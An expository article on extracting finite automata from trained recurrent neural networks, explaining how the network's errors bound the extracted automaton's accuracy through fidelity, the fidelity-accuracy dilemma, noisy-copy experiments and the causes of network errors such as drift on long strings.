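# How a recurrent network's errors limit the accuracy of an automaton extracted from it

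## What does it mean to extract an automaton from a recurrent network?

Automaton extraction converts a trained recurrent neural network into a finite automaton, a machine of states and arrows that a person can draw on paper and follow by hand. A recurrent network trained on enough strings labeled "yes" or "no" will usually learn to label new ones, but it does not come with a readable statement of the rule behind its answers, which the automaton is meant to provide.

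Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trace automaton extraction to C. Lee Giles and colleagues, who in 1991 and 1992 recovered automata from small networks that had learned simple artificial languages. The test languages have hardly changed since. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, still start with seven toy languages from 1982, and *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses variants of the same seven.

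### The recurrent network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each symbol. That vector is the hidden state. Write x(t) for the t-th symbol and h(t) for the hidden state after it. The working of the network then fits on two lines:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

Here h(0) is a fixed starting vector, f is the learned update function, and g turns the hidden state into a yes or a no. In the simplest kind of recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, f(h, x) = tanh(Uh + Vx), where U and V are tables of learned weights and tanh maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained networks of this kind with 100 numbers in the hidden state, so U alone holds 10,000 weights, too many for a person to read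 a rule from. The LSTM and the GRU, two later designs that cope better with long sequences, have a more complicated f but the same overall structure.

The hidden state is the only memory in these equations, so h(50) holds everything the network retains of the first fifty symbols. If two different strings lead to the same hidden state, the network will therefore give the same answers for any symbols that follow. This makes extraction possible, and van Rossem and Saxe (2025) base a procedure on it in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They create one state for each string, draw an arrow for each next symbol, and treat two strings as one state if their hidden vectors coincide. If enough vectors coincide, every arrow eventually leads to a state that already exists, and the automaton is finite.

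Nothing guarantees this in general. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) remark in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that a network with a yes-or-no output can already be regarded as a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. The hard part of extraction is getting a finite machine from it.

### The finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the start state. Each state is labeled yes or no and has one fixed next state for each symbol. The DFA reads a string one symbol at a time, moving to the corresponding next state after each symbol, and outputs the label of the state where it ends.

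Take the rule "no 000 anywhere in the string", over the symbols 0 and 1. To apply it one does not need to remember the whole string. It is enough to know how many zeros the string currently ends in, and whether 000 has already occurred. That gives four states:

| State | What has happened so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | no 000; the string is empty or ends in 1 | q1 | q0 | yes |
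| q1 | no 000; the string ends in one 0 | q2 | q0 | yes |
| q2 | no 000; the string ends in two 0s | q3 | q0 | yes |
| q3 | 000 has occurred | q3 | q3 | no |

On the string 10010, the machine starts in q0 and moves to q0, q1, q2, q0 and q1. The answer at q1 is yes, so the machine accepts. On 10001, it moves to q0, q1, q2, q3 and q3, and rejects. No arrow leads out of q3 because a string that has broken the rule must be rejected whatever follows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, call such a state a "garbage state". Some authors leave it out and let a missing arrow stand for rejection, so the same machine can have four states in one paper and three in another.

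### Regular languages and the Tomita grammars

Here a language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it. Intuitively, regular languages are those that can be recognised with a fixed amount of memory, however long the string. Balanced parentheses are the standard example of a language that is not regular, because recognising them requires counting the brackets that are still open, and that number has no upper limit.

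The Myhill-Nerode theorem, as stated in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020), makes the intuition exact. Two beginnings of strings are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same verdict for both. A language is regular if and only if its beginnings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest DFA for the language has one state for each class. In the "no 000" language, the beginnings 1 and 01 are equivalent, but 0 and 00 are not, because adding a 0 to the first gives 00, which is in the language, while adding a 0 to the second gives 000, which is not. Comparing other beginnings in the same way gives four classes, one for each row of the table.

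"No 000" is number 4 of the Tomita grammars. These are seven small regular languages over 0 and 1 that Tomita proposed in 1982, and they became the standard test set for extraction. The last column gives the number of states in each language's smallest DFA, including the garbage state if there is one.

| Grammar | Strings in the language | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
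| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

Merrill and Tsilivis mention that the definitions vary slightly between papers. For grammar 3, the variation changes which strings belong to the language. The wording in the table is close to that of Wang and colleagues. Taken literally, it includes 100110, because the only odd run of 1s is the first symbol and two 0s follow it. The formula that Weiss and colleagues give excludes 100110, because an odd run of 0s comes somewhere after an odd run of 1s. A network that had learned one version perfectly would therefore appear to make errors if it were scored against the other.

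### The target, the network and the automaton

Every extraction experiment on such a language involves the target language L, which is the set of strings the network was meant to accept, the trained network N, and the extracted automaton A. Much confusion comes from comparing the wrong two. To bring N close to L, the experimenter labels strings according to L and adjusts the weights until N reproduces the labels. Extraction is then meant to bring A close to N. Weiss and colleagues explicitly aim for a DFA that classifies strings as the network does, regardless of L.

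So there are two different scores. Let T be a set of test strings, and write L(x), N(x) and A(x) for the yes or no that each assigns to a string x. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define both scores in a way that comes to this:

accuracy of N = share of the strings x in T with N(x) = L(x)

accuracy of A = share of the strings x in T with A(x) = L(x)

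fidelity of A = share of the strings x in T with A(x) = N(x)

L does not appear in the last line. One can measure fidelity without knowing the right answer to a single test string, and this is also the reason why a high fidelity is no evidence that the answers are right. (The vocabulary in the literature is not uniform. When Weiss and colleagues report the "accuracy" of an extracted DFA, they usually mean its agreement with the network, which is fidelity.)

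A made-up example shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose that training on "no 000" went slightly wrong, and N behaves exactly like the four-state table except in q3, where a 1 leads back to q0. In effect, reading a 1 erases the network's record of the violation. Suppose also that extraction is perfect, so A is the table with this one wrong transition. The string 10001 contains 000, so L assigns it a no, but N and A both accept it. On this string, A is therefore faithful to N but wrong about L.

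A agrees with N on all 32 strings of length 5, so its fidelity is 100%. Eight of the 32 contain 000, and in four of those (00001, 00010, 00011 and 10001) a 1 comes after the zeros, so both N and A get them wrong. Each gets 28 of the 32 right, an accuracy of 87.5%. But testing only strings of up to three symbols would have shown 100% accuracy for both, since the wrong arrow makes no difference before the fourth symbol.

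Both scores depend on the test set as much as on the model, and the mix of accepted and rejected strings matters as well as their length. Grammar 1 contains exactly one string of each length, so a useless automaton that rejects everything would get 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of length 10 right, an accuracy of 99.9%. Wang and colleagues class grammars 1, 2 and 7 as very lopsided in this way, and grammars 5 and 6 as relatively balanced.

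The two scores should also come from the same strings. For grammar 6, Slimi and colleagues report a network with 99.89% accuracy and an extracted three-state automaton with 100% fidelity. Probably the automaton is correct and the strings used to measure fidelity happened to miss the network's errors. The correct machine for grammar 6 has three states, and any other machine of that size would misclassify far more than one in a thousand long random strings, so the automaton is unlikely to share the network's few mistakes.

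Extraction relies on test strings because it seems hard to prove that A and N agree on every string. For two DFAs, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. Weiss and colleagues expect the problem to be intractable when one of the two is a network, and they use an approximation. Marzouk proves a stronger result for a related case, in which the network assigns probabilities to strings instead of accepting or rejecting them. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a network and a simple probabilistic automaton are equivalent.

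Most methods for extracting A from N belong to one of two families. Methods in the first family record the network's hidden states and group nearby ones together, so that each group becomes a state of the automaton. Methods in the second query the network on a series of strings and build an automaton that fits the outputs.

### Why people extract automata

The oldest reason to extract an automaton is to understand what a network has learned, or how it learned it. Van Rossem and Saxe trained an RNN on all strings of up to ten symbols to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, a task that needs only two states. They extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for each training string, which is memorisation. Then, around when the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton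 was finite, and the network started to answer correctly on strings far longer than those it had trained on (tested up to length 10,000). The sequence of automata shows what changed in the network during training, while a curve of the error over time shows only that something did.

The second reason to extract an automaton is to check the network. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, a 2022 paper on networks with a built-in set of states, considers applications where people must thoroughly understand a model before deploying it. Test scores alone are a poor substitute for that understanding. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. During extraction, they found within seconds that it wrongly accepted "25.net". An automaton also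 allows model checking, a family of methods that software engineers use to prove properties of finite-state systems. Marzouk names this as a main practical use.

Others extract an automaton to replace the network. Ginn and colleagues extract transducers, which are finite automata that also write output, for jobs such as producing the inflected forms of a word. Transducers need little enough computation to run in a phone keyboard, but an expert may need around forty hours to write one by hand for a single language. For Tajik, the extracted transducer was as accurate as the handmade one, at 93.8%. For Ingrian, it reached 43.8%, against 92.9% for the expert's. Ginn and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the network carries over into the transducer.

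The right score depends on the motive. Someone who wants to understand or check N needs fidelity, so the automaton should reproduce N's mistakes too. An automaton that rejected "25.net" would have hidden that network's important mistake of accepting it. Someone who wants to replace N needs accuracy, and loses nothing if the automaton doesn't reproduce N's mistakes.

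## In what sense can the automaton be no more accurate than the network?

When an extracted automaton A and its network N give the same answer on a string, either both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on every string, A makes exactly the errors N makes, so the two have the same accuracy.

*NN2Rules* (2022) turns a non-recurrent neural network into a complete list of rules that always agree with it, so the list has the same test accuracy as the network. A shorter list is easier to read, but its fidelity is below 100% and its accuracy is slightly lower.

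*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) also makes the automaton and the network equally accurate, but does so by skipping extraction. The network stores the probability of moving from each automaton state to every other, and training gradually pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1. By the end, the network is itself a DFA, with no separate automaton whose output could differ, so any remaining errors come from training.

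Ordinary extraction does not guarantee that the automaton always agrees with the network. When the two sometimes disagree, the automaton can be more accurate than the network, but there is a limit on how far apart their accuracies can be.

### Inherited, introduced and repaired errors

Each test string falls into one of four groups:

| | A is right | A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **N is right** | both right | introduced error |
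| **N is wrong** | repaired error | inherited error |

People who update machine-learning models also count introduced and repaired errors separately. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compare an old image classifier with its replacement, and call the introduced errors "negative flips" and the repaired ones "positive flips". *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts predictions into the same four groups when a model gets more training data. In extraction, N corresponds to the old model and A to the new one.

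Now let "inherited", "introduced" and "repaired" stand for the shares of test strings in those groups, and let error(N) and error(A) be the shares that N and A get wrong. Reading along the bottom row and down the right-hand column of the table gives

error(N) = inherited + repaired

error(A) = inherited + introduced

Subtract the first line from the second, and the inherited errors cancel:

error(A) = error(N) + introduced − repaired

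This identity holds on every test set and for every extraction method. A is more accurate than N if and only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

The bound follows in one more step. Let d be the share of strings on which A and N disagree, which is 1 minus the fidelity. With only two possible answers, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so d = introduced + repaired. The difference between two shares cannot be larger than their sum, and therefore

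error(N) − d ≤ error(A) ≤ error(N) + d

An automaton with 97% fidelity is thus at most three percentage points more accurate than its network, and at most three points less.

The bound also has a geometric interpretation. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the distance between two languages as the probability that they differ on a random string. By this definition, error(N) is the distance from N to the target language L, error(A) is the distance from A to L, and d is the distance from A to N. The bound is then the triangle inequality, error(A) ≤ d + error(N).

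### A thousand strings

Suppose N is wrong on 80 of 1,000 test strings. A disagrees with N on 30 strings, and 20 of those are among N's errors. A is right on these 20 because there are only two possible answers. On the other 10, N is right and A is wrong. A also makes the same error as N on the remaining 60 strings that N gets wrong, so it is wrong on 70 in total. The identity gives the same number: 80 + 10 − 20 = 70. A's accuracy is therefore 93%, compared with 92% for N.

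At the same fidelity of 97%, A could have been wrong on as few as 50 strings, if N had misclassified all 30 strings on which the two disagreed, or as many as 110, if N had misclassified none of them. If N had misclassified 15 of those 30 strings, the two models would have been equally accurate.

So for A to be more accurate than N, more than half of the disagreements have to fall on N's errors, even though those errors make up only 8% of the strings. Disagreements scattered at random would hit an error about 2 times in 30, and A would then be wrong on roughly 105 strings. An automaton that disagrees with a good network will therefore nearly always be less accurate, unless something concentrates the disagreements on the network's errors.

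A badly extracted automaton can also lose far more accuracy than a good one can gain over the network. An automaton cannot correct more errors than the network makes, and according to Marzouk, most experiments count a network as having learned its language only if it scores over 99% on a test set. That leaves the automaton less than one percentage point to gain on that test set.

For yes-or-no outputs one can also run the calculation backwards:

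repaired = (error(N) + d − error(A)) / 2

introduced = (error(A) + d − error(N)) / 2

In the example, these give (80 + 30 − 70) / 2 = 20 and (70 + 30 − 80) / 2 = 10. Readers can therefore calculate the number of repaired and introduced errors from the published network accuracy, automaton accuracy and fidelity, even if nobody counted those errors separately, as long as all three figures come from the same strings.

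### From test strings to all strings

On a fixed test set, the identity and the bound follow from counting strings. The set of all strings is infinite, so a share of it depends on how likely each string is. Ye and colleagues generate a string letter by letter and stop with a probability of 1% at each step, which gives an average length of 99. Under any such rule, the identity and the bound hold for probabilities just as they do for counts.

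They hold only for that rule, however, so a value of d measured on short strings does not carry over to long ones.

In practice, d is estimated from random strings. A standard inequality, which Ye and colleagues use for their own measurements, gives the number of strings needed. Estimating d to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 strings.

Showing that d is exactly zero is much harder, even over a finite set of strings. For networks that assign weights to strings, *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that comparing the network with a probabilistic automaton over such a set is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. Perfect agreement is therefore mostly a theoretical limiting case, except where the construction guarantees it.

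### More than two outputs

Some networks choose among many answers. For instance, a network that inflects verbs may produce one wrong form while the transducer extracted from it produces a different wrong form. This disagreement neither corrects an error nor adds one.

The identity still holds in this case, because it depends only on whether each model is right or wrong. The bound also holds, but it is looser because d now includes strings on which the two models give different wrong answers. The backward calculation no longer works. Suppose there are again 1,000 inputs, with 80 network errors and 30 disagreements, but the 30 consist of 12 repaired errors, 8 introduced errors and 10 inputs on which the models give different wrong answers. A is then wrong on 80 + 8 − 12 = 76 inputs. The formulas would give 17 repaired and 13 introduced errors, 5 too many of each.

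Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image network with many classes, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. Both copies had an accuracy of 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. Assuming an even split between new errors and repairs, they put the negative flips at 5.2%. The true figure is lower if the 10.4% includes pictures that both copies label wrongly in different ways. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't prove that two models agree, and an automaton with exactly its network's accuracy may have introduced many errors and repaired equally many.

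### Zhou's dilemma

In the thousand-string example, the automaton gained accuracy by being less faithful to the network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Under the standard criteria at the time, which Andrews and colleagues had proposed in 1995, extracted rules were supposed to have both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou's algorithm produced high fidelity with moderate accuracy in one configuration and moderate fidelity with high accuracy in another, and the criteria gave no basis for choosing between them.

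In his proof, Zhou adds to the test set one string that the network gets wrong, and assumes that the extracted rules can still be adjusted on that string. The rules lose accuracy if they copy the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the right one. Zhou wrote mainly about if-then rules, but he mentioned automata extracted from recurrent networks and expected most of the discussion to apply to them too, and all of it does when the outputs are yes or no.

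One can also say exactly how large the conflict is. Every string that N gets wrong adds to just one of A's two scores, since A matches either N or L. Every string that N gets right adds to both scores or to neither. Counting both kinds gives

accuracy(A) + fidelity(A) = 2 − error(N) − 2 × introduced

In the example, the automaton's accuracy and fidelity scores, 93% and 97%, add up to 190%, and the maximum for any automaton is 192%. Removing the 10 introduced errors would reach that maximum by raising both scores by one point, to 94% and 98%. After that, each point gained in accuracy lowers fidelity by a point. At the extremes, an automaton has either 100% fidelity and 92% accuracy or 92% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

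Zhou's argument is correct, but it applies only to the strings that the network gets wrong. He wrote that high fidelity and high accuracy often cannot be obtained together, which overstates the problem for a well-trained network. If the network is right on 99.9% of strings, a perfectly faithful automaton is also right on 99.9%. The conflict between fidelity and accuracy therefore doesn't explain why an automaton extracted from such a network would score 80% on either measure.

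Zhou proposed judging an extracted model by its accuracy when the aim is to replace the network, and by its fidelity when the aim is to understand the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, defends the same division and sees no coherent compromise between the two. When the aim is understanding, he calls a model that generalizes better than the network "an actively bad result". *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same distinction and observes that related work on tree ensembles compares predictive performance but neglects fidelity.

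Choosing one score to optimize is reasonable, but reporting only that score is less so. Readers need both of the automaton's scores and the network's accuracy to distinguish the network errors that the automaton repaired from the errors it introduced.

### What the weights compute and what the architecture could compute

The language that the trained network accepts limits the accuracy of a faithful automaton, even if a network of the same design could accept a different language after better training.

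A recurrent network of modest size can reproduce the four-state "no 000" automaton exactly. In the made-up network described earlier, however, reading a 1 erases the record of a violation, so the network rejects only strings that end in 000. In effect, it has learned the language "does not end in 000" perfectly. More training could correct the weights without changing the architecture, but extraction leaves the weights as they are. A faithful automaton will therefore recognize the same language as the network, however capable the architecture is.

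The language the network accepts can differ from L even when the network's test score is perfect, as with the email network that accepted "25.net". A faithful automaton reproduces such errors, including those nobody has found.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that recurrent networks can learn some languages that are not regular. No DFA agrees on every string with a network that has learned such a language, so the exact equality never applies to it, only the bound with d above zero.

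### The argument from information

There is a more general argument that the automaton cannot improve on the network, and it doesn't assume any particular fidelity. Marzouk describes the usual experiment as a kind of encoding and decoding. Training encodes the language L in the weights, and extraction decodes the weights into an automaton. Training uses only a random sample of strings, so the process inevitably loses some information about L. Extraction cannot recover that information, because the weights are all it has to work from. (A method that only queries the network has even less, namely the network's answers.)

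By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no processing of the weights can increase the information they contain about L. This seems to imply that A cannot be closer to L than N is.

That step is a mistake, because an automaton can agree with L more often than the network does without containing any more information about L. Suppose a network learned L perfectly, but someone swapped the labels on its output. Its accuracy is now 0%, but an automaton that reverses its answers has an accuracy of 100%.

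Similarly, a reader who knows how to spell can correct most of the misprints in a badly printed book without seeing the manuscript. The reader has no new evidence about what the author wrote, but assumes that the author used real words, and that assumption is usually right.

The corresponding assumption in extraction is that a few discrete states are enough. Suppose a network agrees with the rule "no 000" except on a handful of scattered long strings. An automaton needs extra states to reproduce each exception. A method biased toward small automata may leave the exceptions out and return the correct four-state machine, which would be more accurate than the network.

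### Testing the argument with noisy copies

Ye and colleagues tested the information argument almost directly, although they used artificial devices instead of neural networks. They generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and made a faulty copy of each. A learning algorithm then built a new DFA by querying only the copy, and they checked whether the new DFA was closer to the original than the copy was.

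In one version, the copy had a small fixed probability of giving the wrong answer on each string. In another, the errors followed a pattern. The copy kept a running count that rose or fell with each letter, and it wrongly accepted strings on which the count ended at zero or below. The table gives average results per million strings. The last two columns are not in the original paper but follow from the other figures by the backward calculation.

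| Errors in the copy | Copy wrong | New DFA wrong | Disagreements | Repaired | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, 0.1% | 1,000 | 60 | 1,030 | 985 | 45 |
| random, 0.25% | 2,500 | 3,330 | 5,680 | 2,425 | 3,255 |
| random, 1% | 10,000 | 126,250 | 133,200 | 8,475 | 124,725 |
| counting, about 0.14% | 1,430 | 2,090 | 1,210 | 275 | 935 |

A DFA built only from a faulty source can be more accurate than that source. In the first row, the new DFA made about one-sixteenth as many errors as the copy.

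When the errors were random, the new DFA repaired most of the copy's errors at every noise level. Even at 1% noise it repaired about 85% of them, but it also introduced about 125,000 new errors. This is probably because the algorithm treated the wrong answers it encountered as real features of the language and added states to fit them, and each unnecessary state then caused errors on many other strings.

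The counting errors had a pattern, and the new DFA repaired only about a fifth of them. On average, it was less accurate than the copy at every level of counting noise that Ye and colleagues tried. They conclude that the algorithm handles small amounts of unstructured noise well but starts to learn the noise when it has structure.

The pattern of a trained network's errors therefore matters. The errors are probably more structured than random flips, since a single wrong transition affects every string that passes through it. Still, extraction does seem to repair some errors in real networks. Zhou notes that many researchers had seen extracted rules generalize better than the network they came from. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on 54 random regular languages, and in 36 cases the extracted automaton accepted exactly the target language. Such an automaton makes no errors, so it is at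 least as accurate as its network. But having fewer states helps only when the target language needs few, and in one other case the same method stopped too early, at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

### What remains of the information argument

The weaker conclusion that no method can guarantee an improvement from the weights alone still holds. Suppose a method returns an automaton that disagrees with the network on some strings. If the target language is the one the network accepts, the network is perfect and every disagreement is an error introduced by the method. This possibility cannot be ruled out from the weights, because they are the same whichever language the experimenter had in mind.

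A preference for small automata does not always help, as in the "no 000" example. The smallest DFAs for "no 000" and "does not end in 000" both have four states, so if a network accepts exactly the second language, preferring fewer states would not favor the DFA for the first.

A single labeled string would decide between the two languages. The string 0001 contains 000 but doesn't end in it, so the first language excludes it and the second includes it. Someone who knows that 0001 is not in L can discard the second automaton, but that knowledge comes from L and not from the network's weights.

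Extraction can use labels as well as the network's weights. Wang and colleagues formally define it as a procedure with two inputs, the trained network and a set of labeled strings. In their experiments they grouped the hidden states into 3 to 15 clusters, and each number of clusters can yield a different automaton. An experimenter who kept only the automaton that scored best on labeled strings would be using evidence about L from outside the weights. Even the original training labels would count as outside evidence, because a network can misclassify some of the strings it was trained on.

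An automaton chosen in this way can be more accurate than its network without contradicting the information argument, though the identity still applies. The gain may come from the labels, so a fair comparison would let the network benefit from them too, for example by training several networks and using the same labels to choose the best one.

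## Where do the network's own errors come from?

A faithful automaton reproduces its network's errors. Those errors can arise because the training strings fit several rules, training settles on poor weights, the network has too few hidden units, or its hidden state drifts on long strings. Breaking down the test score by string length often helps tell these causes apart.

### Training strings that fit several rules

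Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a finite set of strings, but many rules give the same answers on any finite set. The shortest string that separates "contains no 000" from "does not end in 000" is 0001, so a network trained only on strings of up to three symbols could learn either rule and score perfectly in training.

If the network settles on "does not end in 000" when the experimenter meant "no 000", its accuracy on random strings depends heavily on their length:

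| String length | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 61.7% | 33.8% | 14.2% |

Its accuracy falls because a longer random string is more likely to contain 000 somewhere before the end.

More training strings narrow the choice of rules. If two DFAs, one with a states and the other with b, accept different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than a + b. The 255 strings of up to seven symbols are therefore enough to single out "no 000" among all DFAs with at most four states. But a network with 100 hidden units isn't limited to four states. It could keep a separate state for every training string and give arbitrary answers on anything longer.

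### Training that settles on poor weights

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps meant to reduce the error. It can end up at weights that no small step improves, even though much better weights exist. One sign of this is that networks with the same design and training strings get very different scores depending on their random starting weights.

*Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) reports training four kinds of recurrent network on the Tomita grammars, from ten random starts each. On grammar 6, the standard deviation of the test accuracy was 15.81 percentage points for LSTMs, 23.85 for GRUs and 26.35 for MIRNNs. It was zero for second-order networks, which have a separate table of recurrent weights for each input symbol.

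The individual networks behind these figures probably each scored close to either 100% or 50%, which is what guessing gives on a balanced test set. If nine networks score 100% and one scores 50%, the standard deviation is 15.81, exactly the LSTMs' figure. Five networks at each score give 26.35, exactly the MIRNNs' figure, and three failures in ten give 24.15, close to the GRUs' figure. So it seems that one LSTM, about three GRUs and five MIRNNs never learned the rule, while others of the same size learned it perfectly from the same kind of data.

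A network that is stuck in this way does badly on short strings as well as long ones, and usually on its own training strings too. Dave and colleagues report similar results for test strings of 2 to 50 symbols and of 51 to 100. They also helped small networks learn grammars 3 and 6 by scoring the answer after every symbol during training. That change adds no hidden units, so the small networks must already have had enough.

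### Too few hidden units

Each hidden unit holds one number in the hidden state. In well-trained networks, these numbers often lie close to one of two extreme values. In that case, k units allow at most 2^k distinct hidden states, so "no 000", which needs four states, requires at least two units.

The network must be able to move between states correctly as well as have room for them. Tracking whether the number of 1s is odd or even takes only two states, but a single unit of the simplest kind cannot do it. The unit must keep its value when it reads a 0, which requires a positive weight from the unit to itself, and reverse its value when it reads a 1, which requires that same weight to be negative. A second-order network avoids this problem because it can use different weights for each input symbol.

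Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, argue that a second-order network can reproduce any DFA with n states using n + 1 units, or 5 for "no 000". They write that, to the best of their knowledge, ordinary recurrent networks need at least 2mn − m + 3 units for a language with m symbols, or 17 in this case. But 17 cannot be the true minimum, because Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, build ordinary networks with one unit for each arrow of the automaton, and the "no 000" automaton has only eight.

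A network that is too small gives the same hidden state to strings that it should distinguish, and the errors can start with the shortest strings. Take grammar 5, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and suppose that the network can represent only two states. It might track whether the number of 1s is even and ignore the 0s. It would be right on every string of even length, since an even number of 1s leaves an even number of 0s. It would accept half the strings of odd length, all of which it should reject, so its accuracy would alternate between 100% and 50% as length increased. More training data would not add the missing states.

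A hidden state that is too small is unlikely to cause the errors in most experiments on the Tomita grammars, where the target automaton has at most five states and the network may have 100 units. Size matters more for harder languages. On languages of balanced brackets with several bracket types, Dave and colleagues found that average accuracy rose with the size of the hidden state before leveling off.

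### Drift on long strings

A network may have enough units and respond correctly to every short string, yet fail on long ones. Its hidden state consists of continuous numbers, and each update can move them slightly away from the values that represent the correct automaton state. The deviation can grow if the next update doesn't correct it, until the network gives the wrong answer.

One neuron is enough to show this. Suppose that it should remember a single bit, with values above 0.5 standing for 1 and values below 0.5 for 0. At each step its value h changes to

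h' = sigmoid(w(h − 0.5) − 0.2)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight w determines how strongly the neuron reinforces its own value, and the −0.2 is a small constant pull towards 0. Start the neuron at 0.95, a clear 1. With w = 3, the first step gives sigmoid(3 × 0.45 − 0.2) = sigmoid(1.15) = 0.76. The table continues the calculation and adds two larger weights.

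| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 25 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| w = 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| w = 8 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With w = 3, the neuron loses the bit at the fourth step. It would also have ended up at 0.33 if it had started at 0.05, a clear 0, so eventually no trace of the original bit remains. With w = 8, a neuron that starts at 0.95 settles near 0.97, and one that starts at 0.05 settles near 0.02. The strong feedback also corrects disturbances, because any value above about 0.55 returns to about 0.97. The neuron has one resting value when w is below about 5.2 and two, one for each bit, when w is above that.

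The neuron with w = 5 keeps the bit for 24 steps and then loses it, so a test on strings of up to 20 symbols would not distinguish it from the neuron with w = 8.

Drift therefore typically shows up as a perfect or nearly perfect score up to some length, followed by a decline. Mali and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on much longer ones. Here are three of their results:

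| Longest test strings | 60 | 120 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, grammar 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 72.5% |
| LSTM, grammar 5 | 99.99% | 98.5% | 82.5% | 68.5% |
| Second-order network, grammar 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.99% | 98.5% |

They attribute the LSTMs' decline to memorizing patterns in the training data. Drift seems more likely to me­chanically explain grammar 1, where the network only has to remember whether a 0 has occurred, which is a single bit. Memorized strings of up to 50 symbols would hardly have produced a perfect score on strings of up to 120. (The figures need some caution, though. For transformers, a non-recurrent kind of network, the same tests give 0% on several grammars, and even guessing should get about half of the yes-or-no answers right.)

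A decline in accuracy on longer strings does not prove drift, since the network with the wrong rule about 000 also declined. But that network already failed on the short string 0001, and its errors did not require its hidden states to move gradually. Tracking the hidden state through one long string can show whether it moves gradually away from its usual values before the answer changes.

A larger weight corrected the drift in the one-neuron example, and training can have a similar effect. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the neurons' activation function. The networks learned to compensate by pushing their neurons to extreme values, and the hidden states formed separate clusters. After a random disturbance, a hidden state returned to its original cluster, and the networks remained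 stable on very long strings.

### How hidden states merge during training

Drift moves a hidden state away from where it should be, but training can also bring together hidden states that should be the same. In a 2025 experiment, van Rossem and Saxe studied how this happens on streaming parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier. The network's states merged after it had memorized the training strings.

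One explanation starts with two strings that require the same answer now and after every possible continuation. Suppose the network gives the correct answer for the first string and a wrong answer for the second. Nearby hidden vectors produce similar answers, so moving the second string's vector towards the first's also moves its answer towards the correct one. Gradient descent can therefore pull the two vectors together even though the training objective has no term for hidden states.

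From a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they derive a rough condition for a complete merger. The two strings must have the same correct answers after every continuation in the training data, and

C < N × G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G reflects the scale of the starting weights and is the factor by which one update initially multiplies the distance between two hidden vectors. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. Because G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with the length of the strings. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, it is 8N for strings of three symbols and 256N for strings of eight. Mergers should therefore start with longer strings, and should need enough data and small enough starting weights.

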